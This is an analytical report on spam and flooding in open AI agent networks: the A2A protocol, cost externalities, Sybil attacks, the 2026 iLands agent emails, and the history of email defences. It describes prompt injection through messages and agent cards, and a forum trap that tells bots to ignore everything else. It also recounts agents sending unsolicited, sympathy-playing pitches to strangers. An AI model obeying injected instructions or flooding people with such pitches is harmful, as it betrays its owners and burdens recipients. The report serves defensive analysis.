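# Spam and flooding in open AI agent networks: postage, deposits and sender reputation

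## Why open agent networks can be flooded

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to act on someone's behalf with little supervision. It reads messages, decides what to do about them, uses other software and writes its own messages. An agent network is a set of agents that can find and write to one another. Some networks run inside one company, which decides who may join. In an open network, anyone may run a sender or a receiver without an operator's approval, much as anyone may set up a website.

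Open networks are useful because agents can contact strangers. For example, someone can use an agent to request quotes from a hundred plumbers' agents that have never heard of it. These requests are unsolicited, meaning that the recipients haven't agreed to hear from the sender, but most of the plumbers will be glad to get them. Spam is unsolicited messages sent in bulk, and a flood is more of them than recipients can afford to read. Email users have dealt with spam for decades, but with agents, the sender no longer needs a person to write the messages, and the recipient pays for a model to read them.

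### How one agent finds and writes to another

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) shows how contact between strangers works. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for software builders, dates the final text of version 1.0 to 12 March 2026. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports that more than 150 organisations backed the protocol by April 2026.

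An A2A agent that takes requests must publish an agent card, a short file of structured text that is usually at a fixed path on the agent's own web domain. The sample card in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes an imaginary route planner. It lists the agent's name, the company that provides it, three addresses that accept messages (one for each transport the agent supports), two skills with example requests, and the login a caller needs, which is a Google sign-in.

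A caller fetches the card and picks the first address whose transport it can use. It then obtains the credentials specified in the card, which happens outside the protocol, and sends them with its message. The message can hold text, files or structured data. The receiving agent either answers directly or opens a task, which is a record with an identifier and a state, such as "working" or "completed", that the caller can follow. If the message asks for a toll-free route to San Francisco airport, a model has to process the request, and the route planner's operator pays for that.

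Building a mailing list takes little more effort. Cards sit at the same path on every domain, so a program with a list of domain names can try each one and keep the cards it finds. The cards have to be public because, as Ghumare points out, new clients can't discover a card behind a login. Teodor (2026) warned against this kind of mass enumeration in *Problem Statement*, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The warning was about break-ins and privacy rather than spam.

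Such a crawl might find few cards today. A2A runs inside the agent platforms of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but the software vendor Lumar's page on adoption, *A2A agent card*, lists no verifiably identified publisher of a public card on the open web. Agents do request the file, according to crawler logs. A2A's exposure to flooding is still mostly a future risk, while the iLands emails of 2026 required only ordinary email.

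*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes an even more open design, a peer-to-peer network of agents on personal devices with no central platform. An agent that needs help compresses its request into a fixed-size digest and broadcasts it, and the agents that receive the digest use a language model to judge whether it concerns them. One broadcast therefore triggers a model call on every machine it reaches. The digest's fixed size limits the computation each call needs, but not the number of calls.

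### What the protocols require of a sender

An A2A server must authenticate every request according to the requirements it has declared. Authentication proves that a message comes from the account or key it names, but not that the sender is honest. The operator decides how to treat authenticated callers. Operators who serve only known partners can refuse everyone else and will see little spam, but those who want business from strangers must give them credentials or ask for none. Ghumare's sample JavaScript server, for example, runs with authentication switched off.

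The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says agents "should" limit the rate of all operations, cap message size and watch for unusual activity such as rapid task creation. In internet standards, "should" marks a recommendation that implementers may set aside for good reason. The specification gives no figures for these limits. Its table of nine A2A errors includes ones for an unknown task and an unsupported version, but none for a caller who has sent too much or must pay first. Agents can use the web's general error codes instead. They may also state their rate limits on an extended card, but only authenticated callers can fetch it. The A2A Project's *Security Guide* for its .NET software kit leaves both rate limiting and authentication to the author of each application.

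The second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) lists settlement among the things A2A does not provide, and describes work by Google Cloud and PayPal on a payment layer that runs beside it. However, an agent card can mark an extension to the protocol as required, and the error table covers callers who lack one. A recipient could use such an extension to demand postage, which here means money or computation that a sender must spend on each message.

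The proposals before the IETF mostly address problems other than flooding. They are Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and which expire within six months and have no standing as standards. *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026) adds encryption and signatures to A2A. Recipients must reject exact repeats of a signed message, but a sender can sign any number of new ones. *An Overview of Messaging Systems and Their Applicability to Agentic AI* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2026) compares six systems on speed, delivery and security. It favours SLIM, which can eject a malicious agent immediately by revoking its access token. Both designs hide the content of messages from the machines that relay them. This protects privacy but prevents relays from filtering spam by content, so recipients must do the filtering.

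Teodor's draft, which had an expiry date of 15 September 2026, comes closest to a rule on unsolicited messages. Agents would be invisible by default and unreachable until both sides had consented, and either side could revoke its consent. But a request for consent is itself an unsolicited message, and some program has to read it and decide. The draft allows introductions through a trusted relay but doesn't limit how many a stranger may request.

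The IETF met in Vienna on 23 July 2026 to consider a working group on agent communication. The IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record a non-binding show of hands, 154 to 51 for forming a group and 124 to 38 against its initial scope. Much of the discussion concerned how agents should pass context to each other, but one participant asked who is responsible for an agent after its session has ended and its credentials have expired. The same question applies to spam, because there must be someone to penalize.

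### Who pays for the reading

Model providers commonly charge by the token, roughly three-quarters of an English word, and charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. Suppose a provider charges $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written (illustrative round figures), and a sender wants to send a 500-token message to 100,000 agents.

A model writes a template once, for a quarter of a cent. The 100,000 copies total about 200 megabytes of text, which a home connection can upload in minutes. To write a new message for each recipient, the model must read perhaps 1,000 tokens of instructions and agent card and then write 500, which costs 0.35 cents a message, or $350 for all 100,000. Each recipient's model reads the message together with, say, 1,500 tokens of its own standing instructions and writes 100 tokens to record its decision, which costs 0.25 cents, or $250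 across all recipients.

| What the sender does | Sender's model bill | Recipients' model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sends one template of 500 tokens | $0.0025 | $250 |
| Has each message written afresh | $350 | $250 |
| Pads the template to 50,000 tokens with copied text | $0.0025 | $5,200 |

With the short template, recipients spend $100,000 for every dollar the sender spends on its model. Cheaper models would not change that ratio, because both bills would shrink together. On these assumptions, writing each message individually costs the sender more than reading it costs the recipients, so this kind of spam already carries a small postage. A sender can reduce that postage by using a cheaper model than its recipients do, or by having the model rewrite only the opening line. The recipients' bill can also be much higher than the table shows. An agent that treats the message as genuine and opens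 a task may call its model twenty times before it gives up, which at the same cost per call turns $250 into $5,000. A cap on message size limits only the padding.

The cost of reading spam is an externality, meaning a cost that falls on someone other than the person who decides to incur it. If the sender earns $20 on each sale, a single sale pays for the template 8,000 times over. With one to twelve sales, the sender profits while the recipients together spend more on reading than the sender takes in. A sender who writes each message afresh needs eighteen sales to cover the cost, but that is still a low rate of about one reply in every 5,700 messages.

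Let *s* be the sender's cost for a message, *v* the sender's expected gain, *r* the recipient's cost of reading it, and *b* the recipient's expected benefit. The sender writes whenever *v* > *s*, but the two parties together gain only if *v* + *b* > *s* + *r*. When *b* is smaller than *r*, as with most spam, senders send some messages that leave the pair worse off, and a charge of *r* − *b* would correct the sender's incentive. When *b* is larger than *r*, senders hold back some messages that the recipient would have welcomed, and a charge suppresses more of them. Nobody knows *b* for certain before reading the message, so any price fixed in advance will be wrong for some senders.

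### What a flood does to its recipients

A recipient can contain wasted reading, the harm shown in the table, by limiting its spending, but during a flood it will then miss genuine messages. Suppose an agent has a budget to read 1,000 messages a day and normally receives 100 that its owner would want. If a flood adds 9,900 more and the agent picks 1,000 of the 10,000 at random, it will read about ten of the genuine messages and miss about ninety, whose senders will get no reply. A model can also take in only so much text at once, so money is not the only constraint.

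A single message can be enough to manipulate an agent. Language models receive both instructions and messages as text, so a message can contain words that the recipient's model treats as an order. This is called prompt injection. In its *Comment on Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, sent to the US standards agency NIST, the industry group against email abuse M3AAWG compares it to the older trick of slipping database commands into a web form, and warns that "every text input is potentially malicious". One such message to an agent with access to a bank account may be worth far more to the attacker than any plausible postage. Volume still helps, because if one agent in 10,000 obeys, 100,000 messages will find about ten. Ghumare also describes attacks in the opposite direction, in which an agent card's description contains instructions aimed at the model of any agent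 that fetches it.

### Many identities and few gatekeepers

A limit on each sender's messages doesn't prevent flooding if one party can pose as many senders by creating multiple identities, which is called a Sybil attack. If the limit is ten messages a day, a spammer with a thousand identities can still send 10,000. Zhang and colleagues name two motives for Sybil attacks, amplifying influence and evading punishment. A spammer has both, since each new identity has a fresh quota and no bad record.

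Identities can take almost no effort to create. In Chapman's draft, an agent's identity is a cryptographic key, which any computer can generate in a fraction of a second, and the draft treats linking a key to a legal or natural person as out of scope. The benefit is that agents need no one's permission to obtain an identity, and anyone can check a signature offline, even after the signer's service has shut down. Ghumare explains that a valid signature on an agent card shows that nobody has altered the card, but the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

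Making identities scarce would weaken the attack, but someone would then have to issue them. This defence can lead to central control, where one party or a few can stop messages that recipients would have accepted, and senders have no practical way around it. A recipient that blocks a sender from its own inbox doesn't have this power, and neither does Google when one route planner asks for a Google sign-in. But if nearly every agent accepted only that sign-in, Google could cut a sender off from nearly all of them by closing its account. Whoever issued SLIM's access tokens across a whole network would have the same power, as would whoever kept the only catalogue of agents that everybody consulted.

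### Five questions for any defence

The defences that people have tried or proposed differ on five points.

1. **What does a sender spend?** The cost may be money, computation or waiting time, and it may fall on each message or only on each new identity. For a template sent over A2A to agents that accept anyone, it is close to nothing.
2. **Who sets the price or the rule?** Each recipient can do so for its own inbox, or an operator can do so for everyone.
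3. **Who can exclude a sender?** The answer matters most where the sender has no other route to people who would have listened.
4. **What is the newcomer cost?** This is what an honest sender with no history must pay or endure before strangers will read its messages. A network that admits only established senders has no flood, and the agent looking for a plumber cannot use it.
5. **What would a determined attacker pay?** An attacker may buy identities in bulk, run its calculations on stolen machines, or write only to the agents most worth deceiving, so its real cost can be far below the price that an honest sender faces.

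## The iLands emails of 2026

In August and September 2026, journalists, academics and software developers began receiving emails from AI agents that offered paid work or asked for money. Many came from iLands, a platform where people create agents that look for work online. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler and Maiberg, 2026) lists offers to fact-check an article for $20, describe what street-view maps show, and explain what an AI agent is. Another agent asked a games site to advertise its five-page adventure (Codega, 2026, *An "AI Agent" is begging us to buy their D&D module*).

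Unsolicited email written by AI was already common. In May, *Laying it on thick* (Sloan, 2026) described a sharp rise in promotional emails that seemed to come from people telling a model to find 500 writers and send each a customised message. In that scenario one person decided to contact all 500, whereas on iLands thousands of agents with different owners could each pick their own recipients, and some people were picked repeatedly.

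### Why the agents wrote

Every iLands agent has a balance of tokens, and everything it does uses some of them. These tokens are iLands' own unit, not the ones model providers charge for. The founder, Kaixin Tang, explained them in a post on X that Smith (2026) copied on 10 September. About 1,000 tokens pay for a dollar of computing. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and use an average of about 230 a day, so the starting balance lasts roughly two to six weeks. At zero, an agent enters "Deep Rest", a pause that Tang calls recoverable. Tang counted more than 27,000 agents, 173 of them in Deep Rest.

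An owner can top up the agent's balance, or the agent can earn money itself. At the average rate of spending, one $20 sale would keep an agent running for 87 days. An agent called Yun explained why it had written to the news site Futurism: "I run on an internal token budget that drains with every action." Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, objects that such emails play on readers' sympathy and notes that Yun's profile picture looks like a child.

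The token budget resembles postage, because writing an email uses some of it up. But it also gave agents a reason to send more. Even if an agent spent a full day's average on one email, that email would cost 23 cents, so one $20 sale in every 87 attempts would cover the cost. Many of the agents that wrote to journalists reported no sales, so they were probably losing money. A charge discourages a sender only if whoever pays it cares about the loss. These agents could carry on because their owners topped them up, each new agent arrived with a starting balance, and iLands, according to Tang, was paying much of the computing bill.

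### How many emails there were

Several recipients reported how many of the emails they received. Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness at New York University, gave Koebler and Maiberg a rough estimate. The journalist Ernie Smith gave a count in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), and Tangermann gave one for Futurism.

| Recipient | Emails received | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Jeff Sebo | about 40 | about a week to 15 September |
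| Ernie Smith | over a dozen | three days to 11 September |
| Futurism | more than a dozen | six weeks to 15 September |
| 404 Media, Koebler and Maiberg's outlet | three | a few hours on 15 September |

The emails could come in bursts, such as the four Smith received in three hours on 11 September. The counts are informal. An iLands agent that publishes as favour_ilands pointed out in *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source* that Smith's article has half a dozen emails in two days in one place and over a dozen in three days in another. Both can be true, but neither gives a reliable rate.

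Nobody outside iLands knows how many emails were sent. Kgomo notes in *When the Senders Are Machines* that any claim about scale would need delivery records and a defined period, and no such records are public. The people who published counts are also unlikely to be typical recipients. Journalists are obvious targets for a pitch, and nearly all the emails to Sebo began by mentioning Sebo's research.

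### One email in detail

On 8 September, Kgomo received one of the emails from an iLands agent called Christopher, which had found Kgomo's project, Caveat, on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Caveat lets writers publish from their own servers. The subject line was "Caveat's real competitor isn't Substack". Christopher argued that writers who care about owning their subscriber data already use Ghost, Buttondown or Listmonk, so Caveat needed to show that it was less work to run than Ghost.

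Christopher then offered to deliver a two-to-three-page memo within 72 hours on how those three competitors present themselves, where each is weak, and what Caveat should do at launch. Christopher described itself as "an AI to be straight with you", promised to agree on the scope before any payment, and added that "no is a complete answer". The email also had a line at the bottom with a second disclosure that an AI agent on iLands had sent it.

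This email is hard to object to on its own. It was honest about its sender, it was about the recipient's work, and it made refusing easy. Kgomo worries that these qualities make it more work to deal with. A reader can dismiss a generic pitch after half a sentence, but has to think about a plausible criticism of their own project. Kgomo also separates the email's relevance from whether anyone had invited it and whether the sender would really stop after a refusal. A reader can't tell from the text whether the sender would stop, what instructions Christopher was following, or whether a person had approved the message.

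About a week earlier, the founder of the database company DB Pro had published a very similar email from another iLands agent, Razzlo. Razzlo had also found its recipient on Hacker News, in a thread with more than a thousand comments. It complimented the product's position, named several competitors and offered a research brief within 48 hours for $20. The emails could be alike because iLands gave both agents the same instructions, or because similar language models were searching the same forum for customers.

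### What iLands did

Tang denied that there were shared instructions. In a public apology to Sebo, Tang wrote, "Our review found no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails." Tang accepted that the burden on recipients was real, and said that iLands had added an unsubscribe option and was still reviewing "cross-agent deduplication, rate limits, and stop-contact controls". Koebler and Maiberg confirmed by 15 September that the emails carried an unsubscribe link, which could stop all email from iLands.

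The denial rests on iLands' own review, but it is believable because the agents didn't need a directive. iLands had given them email addresses, a balance that kept falling and a way to refill it. It also kept celebrating the agents whose emails had worked. *The User-Generated Agent Network*, its home page as of 23 October, features Pip, which wrote to the philosopher Henry Shevlin and got a reply and a paid commission. Another featured agent, Zack Addy, wrote to the philosopher Toby Ord and became the first agent in iLands' records with verified dollar earnings. But the page also praises a songwriting agent, Rob, for opening a public shop instead of emailing strangers.

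By then the home page listed 77,508 active agents, nearly three times the number Tang had given in September, though the two figures may not count the same thing. Koebler, who had chosen not to unsubscribe, was still getting several emails a day in December. Koebler (2026) reports in *Viral AI Agents Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are* that the agents now wrote mostly about their own failure. One asked for $600 for an article about working a news beat for 78 days and making nothing. If iLands had introduced the limits across agents by then, they still allowed several emails a day to reach one person.

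Some iLands users also wanted changes, but for the agents' sake. The undated *Petition for Meaningful Changes to iLands* asks the company to make it easier for agents to stay active without significant spending. This would weaken one motive for the emails, but it would also keep more potential senders running.

### Many individually reasonable senders

The usual definitions of spam fit these emails badly. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* compares two such definitions. Spamhaus, which lists sources of spam, defines it as unsolicited bulk email. emailexpert explains this as substantially similar content sent at scale without verifiable permission. M3AAWG's guidance of November 2025 concentrates on deceptive practices that make bulk mail look like one-to-one mail. Christopher's email was unsolicited, but it was written for one reader and did not hide its origin. Whether it was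 bulk depends on who counts as the sender. There may have been only a handful of such emails if the sender is Christopher, but there were at least dozens, and probably far more, if it is iLands.

People can receive a lot of email even when each agent sends very little. Suppose 27,000 agents each send one email a month, all to recipients chosen from the same 500 well-known writers on AI. Each writer will receive an average of 54 emails a month. With 77,508 agents, each will receive about 155 a month, or five a day. Few people would call one email a month excessive, but a limit on each agent would have to be even lower to make much difference.

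These senders may be separate agents with different owners and offers, unlike the identities in a Sybil attack, yet a limit on each of them still fails. Being considerate doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent can't see what the others have sent. Each one may reasonably judge that a single relevant email is worth a stranger's time, but that judgement becomes wrong once fifty others have made it. Unless each message carries some cost, such as a deposit, no agent has much reason to take the others into account.

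Refusals are also less useful when many agents are writing. If Sebo's 40 emails came from 40 agents, Sebo would have to refuse 40 times, even if every agent honoured the refusal. But a rule that stopped all agents from writing to strangers would also block emails that some recipients are glad to get. Shevlin, for example, paid for work from one of these agents.

### What one host can do

iLands was in a good position to intervene because the emails passed through one company. All the ones Smith described came from the domain ilands.app, so a recipient could block the lot with a single rule, and email authentication could confirm the domain. iLands itself could be more selective. Before an agent's email goes out, the host can check a record of everyone its agents have contacted. If the recipient has told any agent to stop, the host blocks the email. If another agent made much the same offer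 last week, or the recipient has already had that day's quota, the host holds it back.

With a quota of one iLands email a day, Sebo would have received seven in a week instead of about 40. iLands, as the host, would then have to choose which seven. Taking the first to arrive would favour fast agents over useful ones, while ranking the emails by quality would make iLands the judge of what Sebo might like to read. This would give iLands a great deal of power over the agents that stay on its platform, though it isn't central control as long as an owner can run the agent somewhere else and still reach Sebo. When Koebler asked iLands about the emails in December, Tang restarted users' agents that had run out of money. Since iLands can restart agents without their owners, it can presumably stop them too.

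The same freedom to leave limits what the host can achieve. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) describes an email from Kudzu, an agent that said it was running on a laptop. The second agent that wrote to DB Pro's founder didn't come from iLands either. iLands' limits don't apply to such agents, and adding limits at other hosts would only partly solve the problem. If fifty hosts each allowed a total of one email a week to any one person, that person could still get fifty a week, more than Sebo did.

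A limit across hosts works only if it is applied somewhere that all the messages can be seen. It could be applied at the recipient's mailbox, which leaves the decision with the recipient or their mail provider. Alternatively, the hosts could share a register of contacts and refusals. Whoever ran the register would learn who was writing to whom, and could block a sender everywhere if all the hosts obeyed it.

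### The agent that wanted a label

On 2 September, the security expert Bruce Schneier published two letters from agents that seem to have been unconnected to iLands. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the letters without vouching for their claims. The first came from an agent signing itself Tenner, which said its operator had given it a rented server, a wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. It said it was not allowed to claim to be human if anyone sincerely asked.

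Tenner ran its own mail server. It got a working address without its own domain, a bank card or a phone by using a free service that gives any machine on the internet a name. Six of its seven emails were accepted. The other letter-writer's server couldn't deliver to most mail providers, so it sent its letter through an established one. An email sender can therefore leave a host like iLands, but the large mail providers still decide whether to accept its mail.

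Tenner's main complaint was that websites have "no channel for a bot that wants to be labelled". It announced that it was an AI in the first line of everything it posted, but the sites' defences treated it like a bot that did not disclose this, returning the same error code to both. Tenner concluded that "every incentive in that design points toward concealment".

This is one agent's account of about twenty hours. Many of the obstacles it met, such as CAPTCHAs and minimum account ages, protect sign-up forms and forums, not inboxes. But the argument also applies to email, because a bot that labels itself gives up the chance of passing for a person and gains nothing. On iLands the label could even hurt the sender, because a recipient can filter out every email with the standard line at the bottom.

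The second letter describes how some sites look for bots that don't identify themselves. The agent that wrote it surveyed Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion forums, and found 257 forums that require an application to join. Eight of those included an instruction for language models in the form. The largest forum, for example, tells bots to ignore everything else and answer 24+24, which exposes models that comply. The agent conceded that such traps only work on naive models.

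A site that wants no bots has little reason to treat labelled ones better, and spammers can easily add a label, so it can't show that a message is worth reading. But a recipient willing to accept some agents' mail could give senders a reason to label it by putting labelled messages in their own folder, with a daily limit, and rejecting any agent caught without a label. This would work if the recipient could catch enough of the unlabelled agents.

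## How email was defended, and who came to control it

Email began as an open network. Any server could deliver mail to any other, and the original protocol could not verify the sender. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, trace how people defended it over the next thirty years. In the mid-1990s, the administrators of individual mail servers wrote their own rules against commercial mail, such as lists of forbidden words. Later defences kept most spam out of inboxes, but they also gave a few companies control over which senders could get in. Some people proposed requiring senders to perform a computation (Hashcash) or put up money (Bonded Sender and Goodmail) instead, but most email is still sent without either.

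### Shared lists of bad addresses

Every computer that sends email has a numerical IP address, which the receiving server sees as soon as the sender connects. A shared blocklist collects the addresses that have sent spam to any of its contributors. The receiving server checks the list through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names. If the sender's address is 192.0.2.7, the server reverses the four numbers and looks up 7.2.0.192 followed by the list's own domain. Any answer means the address is listed, and the server can refuse the message before receiving any of the text. For an agent, such a check would take far less computation than having a model read the message.

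Volunteers ran the best-known blocklists, including Spamhaus and SpamCop, and any server operator could subscribe. Gamba and colleagues describe the criteria for listing as relatively transparent. Listed senders could ask to be removed, and people argued in public about who belonged on a list. Operators chose which lists to use, so no single list could block a sender everywhere, although a popular one could come close. Some lists blocked whole ranges of addresses, which cut off innocent customers of the same provider or people in the same region. Critics called this "digital redlining". Senders could also sue. In 2006 the marketing company e360 won a default judgment of $11.7 million against Spamhaus in the United States, but an appeals court cut the award to $3 in 2011.

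*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how well one blocklist worked against Storm, a botnet, which is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. The Composite Blocking List held four to six million IP addresses that had sent mail to decoy mailboxes. Of the 40,864 Storm machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point. Most of those were already listed when the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam, and half of those listed later were added within an hour and a half. Once a machine was listed, most mail domains accepted a smaller share of its messages, though some of that drop may have come from filters that had learned to recognise the campaign. Many small domains seemed to have no effective defence.

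The lists also drove the growth of botnets, according to Kanich and colleagues, because a spammer whose own address was blocked needed other machines with a clean record. Sending spam from infected computers is a Sybil attack that uses stolen identities. IP addresses are limited in number, and infecting a computer takes some work. An agent that identifies itself only by a cryptographic key can replace a blocked key with almost no effort, so a blocklist of keys would achieve very little.

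### Filters that learn from mail

Content filters judge the message instead of the machine that sent it. A simple statistical filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in wanted mail, then combines the evidence from all the words in a new message:

odds of spam = starting odds × the product, over all words, of P(word | spam) / P(word | wanted)

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the odds start at 1 to 1. If "refill" appears in 5% of spam and 0.1% of wanted mail, it multiplies the odds by 50, which makes the message 98% likely to be spam. If the message also names the recipient's street, which appears in 0.1% of spam and 2% of wanted mail, the odds fall by a factor of 20, leaving 2.5 to 1, or a 71% chance of spam. The formula wrongly treats words as independent, but these filters still worked well enough to be useful. The operator chooses how high the odds must be before the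 filter removes a message, and a lower threshold catches more spam but loses more wanted mail.

Spammers responded by varying their text. Storm's machines filled in templates from lists of subject lines and random identifiers, so each recipient got a slightly different message. Providers then trained their filters on more than words, using data pooled from many customers.

Pooling helps because a large provider can see a campaign as a whole. Suppose a spammer sends a million messages and one recipient in a thousand reports them. A provider that hosts a fifth of the recipients gets 200,000 copies and about 200 reports, and it can act after the first few dozen reports. A company server with 100 mailboxes probably gets one copy at most, and no reports.

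Kanich and colleagues tested some filters by adding their own accounts to the Storm botnet's mailing lists. In its pharmacy campaign, about one message in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox and one in 58,000 reached a Yahoo inbox. None reached a Hotmail inbox. The filtering appliance at the researchers' department let through about one in 760. These results fit the view that large providers filter better, but they cover only one campaign, and the department had set its appliance to be slightly more permissive than the default. The researchers warn against using the results to rank the services.

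### Checking which domain sent a message

Lists and filters don't establish who sent an email. Anyone could write a bank's name in the "From" line, so impostors could exploit any reputation a good sender had built up. Three sender authentication standards, which the industry adopted gradually from the mid-2000s, address this.

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework): the owner of a domain publishes in DNS the addresses of the servers that may send its mail. The recipient's server compares the connecting address with that list.
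- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail): the sending server signs the message with a private key, and the domain publishes the matching public key in DNS. A valid signature shows that the domain took responsibility for the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance): the recipient's server checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner also publishes what should happen to messages that fail, which can be nothing, the spam folder or rejection.

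DMARC is necessary because SPF checks a return address that most readers never see. A spammer could pass SPF using their own domain while showing the bank's name to the reader. Legitimate mail can also fail the checks when it passes through an intermediary. A forwarded message arrives from a server that the original domain hasn't listed as a sender, and a mailing list that adds a line to the subject can break the signature.

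Spammers can pass all three checks by buying a domain for a few dollars and setting it up correctly. Authentication makes it harder to use someone else's name, but it helps against spam mainly by letting receivers tie a sender's reputation to a stable domain. Receivers must then decide how to treat domains with no history.

### The rules for bulk senders

Since February 2024, Google has required bulk senders to authenticate the mail they send to personal Gmail accounts. Its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 or more messages to these accounts within 24 hours. Google counts messages from all of a domain's subdomains together, and a domain that reaches the threshold once is a bulk sender permanently.

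Bulk senders must pass SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC policy, and avoid unsolicited mail. Their marketing messages need a one-click unsubscribe option, and they should honour requests within 48 hours. They should also keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.1%, and never let it reach 0.3%. For a sender of 5,000 messages a day, five complaints would be 0.1% and fifteen would be 0.3%.

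Mail that fails authentication may bounce or go to the spam folder. Google has enforced this more strictly since November 2025, permanently rejecting some messages. Once a sender's complaint rate reaches 0.1%, delivery gets gradually worse as the rate rises. Above 0.3%, the sender also loses access to "mitigation", Google's help with delivery problems, until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row.

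The email marketing firm GMass reports that Yahoo uses the same 0.3% limit but doesn't define a bulk sender. Microsoft introduced similar rules in May 2025, according to the compliance checklist *Google and Yahoo Bulk Sender Requirements*.

Google counts emails by domain, so it treats all the agents writing from ilands.app as one sender. But if each of the platform's 77,508 agents sent one email a month, the total would be about 2,600 a day, which is below the bulk limit even if every recipient used Gmail. A platform could also stay under the limit by giving its agents separate domains.

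Complaint rates have their own weaknesses. A domain can lower its rate by sending more mail that nobody minds, such as password resets. The rate also counts a complaint from someone who got one email the same as a complaint from someone who got fifty. Unless the provider discounts suspicious reports, fifteen hostile accounts could use false complaints to damage the reputation of an honest sender of 5,000 messages.

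The rules also make it harder for strangers to send mail that recipients would welcome. Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues* tells senders to make sure that recipients explicitly opt in, especially if they have never received mail from that address. An agent that asks a hundred plumbers for quotes is far below the bulk limit, but none of the plumbers has opted in.

### What spam earns and what it costs

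Spammers don't publish their financial records, so Kanich and colleagues measured a campaign from inside the Storm botnet. Storm's operators sent instructions to the infected machines through intermediate ones. The researchers ran eight of these intermediaries and changed the links in the spam that passed through them. Recipients who clicked reached a copy of the spammers' pharmacy site, which recorded attempts to buy but took no card details. The researchers added no spam except the copies sent to their own test accounts, since the rest would have gone out anyway.

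| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Share of addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses on the mailing lists | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

About one address in 12 million produced a sale. The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days, or less than $8 per million addresses. The researchers had seen about 1.5% of the botnet, so they estimated that the whole campaign could earn around $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously. They call the assumption behind this estimate dangerous and warn against applying their response rates to other campaigns. Agents that write a personal pitch for each recipient may do much better or much worse.

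Spammers who advertised for someone else's shop typically kept about half of the revenue. In this campaign, that would have been under $4 per million messages. Hiring a botnet to send them cost just under $80 per million, so the researchers inferred that Storm's operators were probably selling on their own account. Postage of a thousandth of a cent per message would have cost more than the campaign took in, if the spammers had paid it rather than the owners of the infected computers.

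*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue, even though the estimate of harm covers only the United States. The paper's May 2012 draft put the ratio for car theft at a third of this.

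A similar ratio could apply to agents. If an agent spends 0.25 cents reading each message, as assumed earlier, the 82.7 million messages that mail servers accepted would have cost about $207,000 to read, or 76 times what the campaign would have earned. Cheap checks that reject mail before a model reads it would save recipients a lot of money, even if they missed some spam.

Another way to stop spam is to cut off spammers' income. In 2011, some of the *Spamalytics* researchers and their colleagues bought goods from sites advertised by spam and traced the payments. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) recounts that three banks handled payments for the sites behind more than 95% of the spam in that study. A spammer can replace a blocked domain in minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank can take weeks, and the old bank may keep hundreds of thousands of dollars it held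 back to cover refunds.

Trademark owners and card networks then tried this. An owner would buy a counterfeit online and report the sale, and the card network would find the seller's bank and require it to act or face fines. McCoy and colleagues tracked the results by making their own purchases. Card sales of counterfeit software collapsed. Online pharmacies suffered less, although some closed and others lost orders or moved to riskier ways of taking payment. The researchers were observing a campaign that others ran and had no control group, but the fall in software sales was steep enough to be convincing.

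This approach still lets honest strangers write, because it penalizes sales rather than messages. But it doesn't stop a sender who wants to hijack an agent rather than sell something to its owner. It also depends on Visa and Mastercard, which could use the same power against lawful businesses.

### What the law changed

In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 allows senders to email commercial messages to anyone who hasn't refused them. The headers and subject line must be accurate, and each message needs a postal address and a working way to opt out. Senders must honour a refusal within ten business days. Regulators, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue offenders, but ordinary recipients can't. The Act also overrode most state laws on commercial email, including a stricter Californian one that was about to take effect. The European Union, by contrast, generally requires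 consent before a company sends marketing email to an individual.

The Act gave legitimate companies a common standard and prosecutors a basis for cases, but it did little to deter people who were already breaking into computers. Storm was sending its pharmacy spam more than four years after the Act took effect. Gamba and colleagues note that researchers found the law lagged behind the technology and left the economics of spam unresolved.

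Congress also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to consider a national do-not-email register. In 2004 the FTC advised against it, because spammers could use the register to find working addresses, and without authentication nobody could reliably identify the spammers who did this. Agent hosts that share a do-not-contact register would face a similar risk. Scrambling the addresses would help only partly, since anyone who could query the register could test guessed addresses against it.

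CAN-SPAM covers a single commercial email as well as bulk mail, so it could apply to agents that offer paid work. But it allows each sender to email a person until that person opts out, and it doesn't limit how many senders can do so.

### Better inboxes and fewer ways to object

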